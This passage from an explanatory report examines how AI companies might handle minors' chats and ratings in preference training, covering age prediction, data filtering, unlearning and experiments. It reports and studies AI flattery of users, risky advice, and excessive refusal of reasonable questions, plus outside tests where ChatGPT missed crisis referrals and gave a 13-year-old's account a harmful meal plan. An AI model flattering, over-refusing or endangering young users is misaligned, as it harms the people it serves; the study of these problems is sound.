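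A panel can be biased too, because volunteers are likely to be confident, interested in technology and on good terms with their parents. A consent box inside an app produces the same bias, but a company can correct some of it more easily with a panel. It can recruit through schools and youth services in several countries, and pay enough to attract teenagers who would not do it for fun.

### Comparing the options

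The ratings in the table are judgments, and they assume that the company carries out each option competently.

| Option | Privacy | Coverage of teenagers' needs | Influence of minors' preferences | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everything | Strong, though the company must identify minors | Poor | None | Low |
| Safety classifiers only | Fair, and good with donated chats | Good for dangers, poor for ordinary advice | None on what counts as a good answer | Moderate |
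| Prompts with adult labels | Fair, because strangers may read the chats | Good for subjects, uncertain for tone | Slight, through style | High with people, low with AI graders |
| Consent from teenager and parent | Good for the user, weaker for friends she mentions | Skewed towards willing families | Full for those who take part | Moderate to high |
| Capped or reweighted ratings | Poor | Broad | Adjustable, but least where minors dominate a topic | Low |
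| Separate reward model | Poor if it uses ordinary chats | Broad | Full on teenagers, none on adults | High |
| Paid youth panel | Strong with invented chats | Depends on recruitment | Chosen by the company | Moderate |

Reweighting has the same privacy risks as full inclusion and fails on the topics that matter most to teenagers, although it is easy to do and sounds like a compromise. Excluding all of minors' chats and ratings protects their privacy but leaves nobody to correct adults' guesses about them. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* similarly argues that, for child safety in general, preventing harm is necessary but on its own treats children as an afterthought.

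Several of the other options work better together. A company could train its safety classifiers on donated chats, have adults use written principles to judge answers to teenagers' questions, and pay a panel of teenagers to check the adults' work. When the panel and the adults disagreed about the girl's quarrel, someone would have to read the teenagers' reasons and decide. That comes much closer to giving teenagers' views due weight than counting their ratings does, and it doesn't require taking any teenager's chats by default.

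A panel of two hundred teenagers can't match the range of people in ordinary use, because it won't include many with a rare illness or many speakers of a small language. If the company has evidence that its model serves such a group badly, it could ask those teenagers and their parents for relevant chats and still have other people judge the answers.

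## Removing minors' data and testing the result

A company that leaves minors' chats or ratings out of preference training first has to find them, and it will miss some. It can limit the misses by working in this order:

1. Combine each user's stated age, verified age and predicted age into one decision about the account.
2. Hold new chats and ratings back from training until it has settled that decision.
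3. Exclude minors' ratings, and the chats that come with them, by the same rule.
4. Trace copies in label sets, test sets and reward models.
5. Check again whenever an account's age category changes.

If the company's policy allows some minors' data, such as chats that teenagers donate with a parent's consent, the company can add that data from a separate list after the removal.

### Combining the evidence about age

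A stated age is more believable when it is low, because a 15-year-old may have reasons to claim to be 18 but few adults claim to be 15. Verification is stronger evidence. OpenAI uses an outside firm, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age. An estimate based on a selfie can wrongly classify a 17-year-old as an adult, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after verification, so prediction can't correct that mistake.

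| What the company knows | What it does with chats and ratings |
|---|---|
| A verified birth date | Admits those from after the 18th birthday |
| A check showed an adult, but gave no birth date | Admits those from after the check |
| A stated age under 18 | Excludes them |
| A stated age of 18 or over, but a prediction of under 18 | Excludes them unless the user verifies an adult age |
| A stated age of 18 or over and a steady adult prediction | Admits them |
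| A new account, or a recent change of category | Holds them |
| No account | Excludes them, because it can't settle the user's age |

These rules favor excluding chats from training, which takes away nothing an adult would notice. By contrast, an adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in the teen version loses features and has to prove their age to get them back. A company can therefore exclude an account from training on weaker evidence than it needs to change what the user sees.

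### How age prediction works

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, ChatGPT's age-prediction classifier uses chat topics, the times of day the account is used, how long the account has existed, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. Such a classifier usually estimates the probability that an account belongs to a minor, and the company chooses the threshold above which it treats the user as one.

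Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* compares OpenAI's system with YouTube's. In August 2025, YouTube began estimating American users' ages from what they search for and watch and how long they have had an account. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. In December 2025 it said that its classifiers flag conversations in which users say they are under 18, and that it was developing a classifier for subtler signs.

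Error rates are hard to find. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure comes from an internal dispute about erotic content. OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, so the current rate may differ. It isn't clear which minors the company tested or how it knew their ages.

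No one seems to have published a rate for the opposite error, mistaking adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, but complaints can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI's help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), an outside test, reported more discouraging results. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. The accounts never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may be unusually hard to classify because they lack the long history of a real teenager's account, but these testers had stated their age directly.

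A company filtering training data has more time to look for signs of a minor than one running a live product. It can search every stored chat for stated ages, school years and mentions of being grounded, then review all of any account where it finds one of these clues. Some clues will be misleading, since a mother may paste in her daughter's message or a novelist may write as a 14-year-old.

### A filtering example

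Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100,000 accounts and minors hold 10% of them. The filter catches 85% of the minors, slightly fewer than the Wall Street Journal's figure implies, and wrongly flags 10% of the adults.

| Accounts | Minors | Adults | Minors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Excluded | 8,500 | 9,000 | 49% |
| Remaining | 1,500 | 81,000 | 1.8% |

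The filter removes most of the minors and a tenth of the adults. More than half of the accounts it removes belong to adults, because adults outnumbered minors nine to one.

The company can catch more minors by lowering how probable it must be that a user is a minor before it excludes the account. The next table shows how the errors might change.

| Filter | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors' share of what remains |
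|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 3% | 3.3% |
| As above | 85% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Very strict | 99% | 60% | 0.3% |

Going from the original filter to the strict one removes 1,000 more minors and 18,000 more adults, or 18 adults for each extra minor. A company with hundreds of millions of users might accept that, since it has more ratings than it needs. But the adults it removes will tend to be students, teachers and parents who help with homework, and their ratings are probably the best evidence from adults about the questions teenagers ask.

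#### Who slips through

The 1,500 minors who remain are the ones who most resemble adults in the data the filter uses. Many will be 16 or 17. Others entered a false birth date, share a parent's account or rarely mention school. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the company detects teenagers who are signed out or gave a false age.

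Some minors give a false age to escape the limits on teenagers' accounts, so the ones left in the data could be more interested than other teenagers in what those limits block, such as romantic roleplay. They may also give more ratings than adults do. If each of the 1,500 gave three times as many as the average adult, minors would supply 5.3% of the remaining ratings, not 1.8%. Their share could be higher still on subjects that attract them.

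To test the filter, the company could ask a random sample of accounts that passed as adults to verify their age. It shouldn't test only accounts that have already verified, since people who lied about their age are less likely to do so. Suppose it asks 1,000 account owners, 600 verify, and 6 of those (1%) are minors. If 5% of the 400 who didn't verify are also minors, the true figure for the sample is 2.6%. The company can't know the ages of those 400, so it should report a range that covers such possibilities.

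### Holding data until the age is settled

Age prediction has little data to use when an account is new, and OpenAI warns that an updated prediction can move a user from the adult version to the teen version. Ratings from an account's first weeks are therefore the riskiest to use immediately.

The company can use its own records to decide how long to wait. Imagine that of every 1,000 new accounts first classified as adult, 20 move to the teen category in the first month, 5 in the second and 1 in the third. Waiting two months would catch 25 of those 26. Even a long wait can't make up for a poor classifier, because it wouldn't catch minors whom the system never identifies.

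During the wait, the chats have to stay linked to the account. The company should also restrict who can read the held data and remove a chat from it when the user deletes that chat. It should not keep data longer than the law allows, even for training.

### Excluding the rating and everything that came with it

Because ratings can reach training even after a user opts out, the same age check should cover both chats and ratings. When the 15-year-old's account fails the check, the company removes her thumbs-up, the conversation about the quarrel, any earlier chats submitted with the feedback, and the record that she returned the next evening.

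If the policy allows adults to judge answers to minors' questions, the company can send annotators the question but should withhold the minor's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An annotator who can see that the user liked a flattering answer may lean towards it.

### Tracing copies

Training data made from a minor's chat can remain after the company deletes the original. By the time the company identifies the user as a minor, an annotator may have ranked four answers to the minor's question, and another model may have rewritten the question to make new training examples. The minor's thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also be a row in the data for two successive reward models.

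Developers also need to search test sets for minors' data, because a test set can influence which version of a model a company releases even though it doesn't train the model directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the safety of its August models, describes a factual-accuracy test made from conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. OpenAI removes identifying details from those conversations but doesn't say whether any came from minors.

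To trace copies, the company can give every chat and rating a random code and attach the same code to anything made from it. It then needs to list the datasets used to train each reward model and chat model. A separate, well-guarded table links the codes to accounts. The data is less anonymous while this table exists, so the company has to decide when to destroy the table. It could reasonably do so after the waiting period and any period in which users can object.

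### When an account changes category

If new evidence shows that a user is under 18 today, the user was also under 18 at every earlier date. The company must therefore remove all the data it has already admitted from that account, as well as exclude new data.

To correct the opposite mistake, where the system took an adult for a teenager, the company needs to know when she turned 18. If a 30-year-old proves her age with a birth date, the company can admit her chats from any time after her 18th birthday. A check that confirms only that she is 18 or over doesn't provide that date.

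ChatGPT can also automatically move users to an adult account before they turn 18. According to OpenAI, users can then verify that they are still under 18, but a parent can't do it for them. OpenAI could keep excluding the account from training until it has a verified birth date. It could also exclude an account if a parent writes that the user is 16, since doing so causes no harm if the parent is wrong.

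### When a minor's data turns up after training

The first and easiest response is to remove the data from future training runs, but this leaves existing models unchanged. If the company trains new models every few months, the old ones will go out of use fairly soon, although a new model trained on an old model's answers could reproduce some of its behavior.

The next response is to retrain the reward model without the minor's ratings, then repeat preference training from a copy of the chat model saved before that stage. A company that used direct preference optimisation has no reward model, so it must retrain the saved copy directly on the remaining ratings.

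Whether repeating the training is worthwhile depends on how much of minors' data was found. Removing 300 ratings out of a million will probably change the scores less than using a different random seed would. Retraining is more likely to be worthwhile when an update to age prediction reclassifies 40,000 accounts at once. The company should add up such discoveries instead of judging each one alone. A regulator's order to delete a model may require more than the technical evidence suggests is necessary.

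A company can also prepare for deletions by the method that *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed, which is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine their predictions. If the company had ten reward models, each trained on ratings from a tenth of the accounts, it would have to retrain only the one trained on the minor's ratings. However, each model would learn from less data, and retraining a reward model would not remove the influence of its earlier scores on the chat model.

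#### The limits of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. A simple version adjusts the model to raise its loss on the unwanted examples, while ordinary training on other examples protects its general abilities.

In tests on language models, unlearning has often hidden information without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues compressed models after unlearning by storing their parameters less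 precisely, as companies often do to save money. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before compression and 83% after it.

These experiments were about facts and texts, and a preference may be harder still to unlearn. A tester can ask a model for a fact that it should have forgotten, but there is no such question for a slight tendency to flatter, which adults' ratings may also support. Pushing the model away from every answer that minors liked would be a mistake, because many of those answers were good.

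A model that has unlearned minors' ratings should be compared with one trained without them from the start. Training that second model is practical for a reward model, and the company may as well then use it. For a chat model, unlearning could serve as a stopgap until the next training run, provided the company doesn't tell users that their data is gone.

### Testing what minors' ratings did

A company can measure the influence of minors' ratings by training two reward models from the same language model with the same settings, one with those ratings and one without. The second model has less data, which could change its scores regardless of what minors prefer, so the company should also train a third model on all the ratings except an equal number from adults on the same subjects. If removing the adults' ratings changes the scores just as much, the cause is the amount of data, not the raters'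 age.

All the models then score the same pairs of answers, including flattering and frank replies to quarrels. The quantity to compare is

Δ = [r₁(flattering) − r₁(frank)] − [r₂(flattering) − r₂(frank)]

where r₁ is the score from the model trained with minors' ratings and r₂ the score from the model trained without them. If Δ is above zero, minors' ratings moved the scores towards flattery. The company should also count how often the winning answer changes, and report both results by subject.

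#### From the reward models to the chat models

A change in scores affects users only if it changes what the chat model writes. The company therefore trains a chat model with each reward model, starting each time from the same saved copy and keeping the other rewards and their weights the same.

If minors disagree with adults, removing their ratings makes the remaining ones more consistent, which can widen the gaps between scores. With the same β, the chat model will then drift further from its starting point. The company should therefore compare the chat models twice, first at the same β, as they would be trained in practice, and then at the same KL divergence from the starting point. If an effect appears only in the first comparison, it may come from stronger training rather than from a change in which responses score higher.

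| Concern | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Flattery | How often the model agrees with users whom independent judges consider wrong, and with users they consider right |
| Risky advice | How often it encourages a dangerous plan or fails to suggest help in a crisis |
| Excessive caution | How often it refuses a reasonable question |
| Different treatment of teenagers | How much each of these changes when the same prompt sounds like a teenager instead of an adult |

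The first row includes its second half because a model can avoid flattery by disagreeing with everyone. For the last row, the company can write two versions of each quarrel, one with a classmate and one with a colleague, and keep the user equally at fault in both. The people who judge the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. Some conversations should run for many turns, since a model that is frank at first may give way when the user insists.

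#### How certain the result is

Two training runs on identical data will differ slightly, so one pair of models isn't enough. Suppose the company trains five pairs, each from a different random starting point, and their average values of Δ are 0.12, 0.05, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.14. The mean is 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.19. A change of 0.12 would raise the flattering answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 53%.

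Giving both chat models the same prompts can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose one model flatters on 38% of 2,000 prompts and the other on 35%. If each model had its own set of prompts, the confidence interval for the difference would run from almost zero to 6 percentage points. With shared prompts, the company can look only at the prompts where the two models differ. If the first model alone flatters on 130 prompts and the second alone on 70, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 4.4 points.

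That calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If 2,000 prompts are 200 quarrels in ten versions each, the company should use a bootstrap. It would draw 200 quarrels at random, allowing repeats, recompute the difference, do this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An interval from one pair of chat models also leaves out the differences between training runs, which the company can capture only by training more pairs. Most of these could be smaller chat models.

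Before starting, the company should write down how large an effect would change its decision. If it would act on a two-point rise in flattery, an interval from −3 to +5 points is inconclusive, and the company would be wrong to report that minors' ratings had no effect.

### Testing without minors' data

The experiment trains models on minors' ratings, so a company that has no right to train on those ratings can't justify the experiment by calling it a test. The company can use two alternatives to the experiment.

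Teenagers can rate invented conversations, with their own and their parents' consent, while a group of adults rates the same ones. The company then adds the teenagers' ratings to its ordinary adult data at the share that minors would have supplied, and compares the resulting model with one that received the adult group's ratings instead. This measures a real difference between teenagers and adults, but it may miss how a 15-year-old rates advice about her own friend while she is still angry.

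Simulated ratings can test only how much a given difference in ratings would change the chat model. The company can alter a tenth of adults' ratings to imitate people who choose flattery 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more often. Suppose the model hardly changes until the difference reaches 20 points. If a panel then finds that minors choose flattery 4 points more often than adults, the company has some reason to think that minors' ratings would matter little. The altered ratings should be mostly on subjects where minors are common, or the simulation will understate minors' effect. Asking a language model to play the teenagers is less useful, because its choices would reflect what it has learned about teenagers from text, including stereotypes.

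### Checks on how the models behave

In August 2026, OpenAI published its first evaluations for users under 18, which use difficult cases drawn partly from real conversations. The scores below compare the main new model with the June version of the model it replaced. A perfect score is 1.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
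| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |

The score fell only for emotional reliance, the category closest to flattery, and it fell very little. OpenAI mentions gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content but also reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier versions. If that second statement covers every category, the test must be small, because with separate samples a rise from 0.725 to 0.865 would normally be significant with more than about 60 examples for each model. OpenAI warns that the scores don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

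OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and challenges. OpenAI had added new safety training for under-18s to the later stages of training, which could have raised the scores even if minors' ratings tended to lower them. OpenAI also ran these tests with its protections for under-18s in place, so the results don't show how the model answers a 15-year-old who has been misclassified as an adult by age prediction.

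Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the product from outside. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in two rounds, the first in July and early August and the second after ChatGPT for Teens launched. In the second round, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. It fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms, but it still refused explicit sexual roleplay.

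Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The missing alerts probably have little to do with preference training, since alerts are a separate part of the product.

The institute used the same prompts and the same kinds of account before and after the launch, so it calls the launch a natural experiment. But OpenAI also replaced the main ChatGPT model on 6 August, near the end of the first round. Some of the differences between the rounds may come from the new model rather than the teen version, which is a set of instructions, filters and features around the model.

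In a later test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, the share of harmful responses rose to 82% when researchers disguised risky requests, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The meal plan in the headline went to an account registered to a 13-year-old. The 82% figure is evidence about determined users and shouldn't be taken as the rate for teenagers who ask plainly.

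None of these tests can show how minors' ratings affected a model, because none compares two models that differ only in those ratings. A company could make that comparison by running the same prompts on its matched chat models. If both missed a quarter of the crisis referrals, removing minors' ratings would not fix the problem, and the company would have to look for the cause in its safety training or its instructions to the model.
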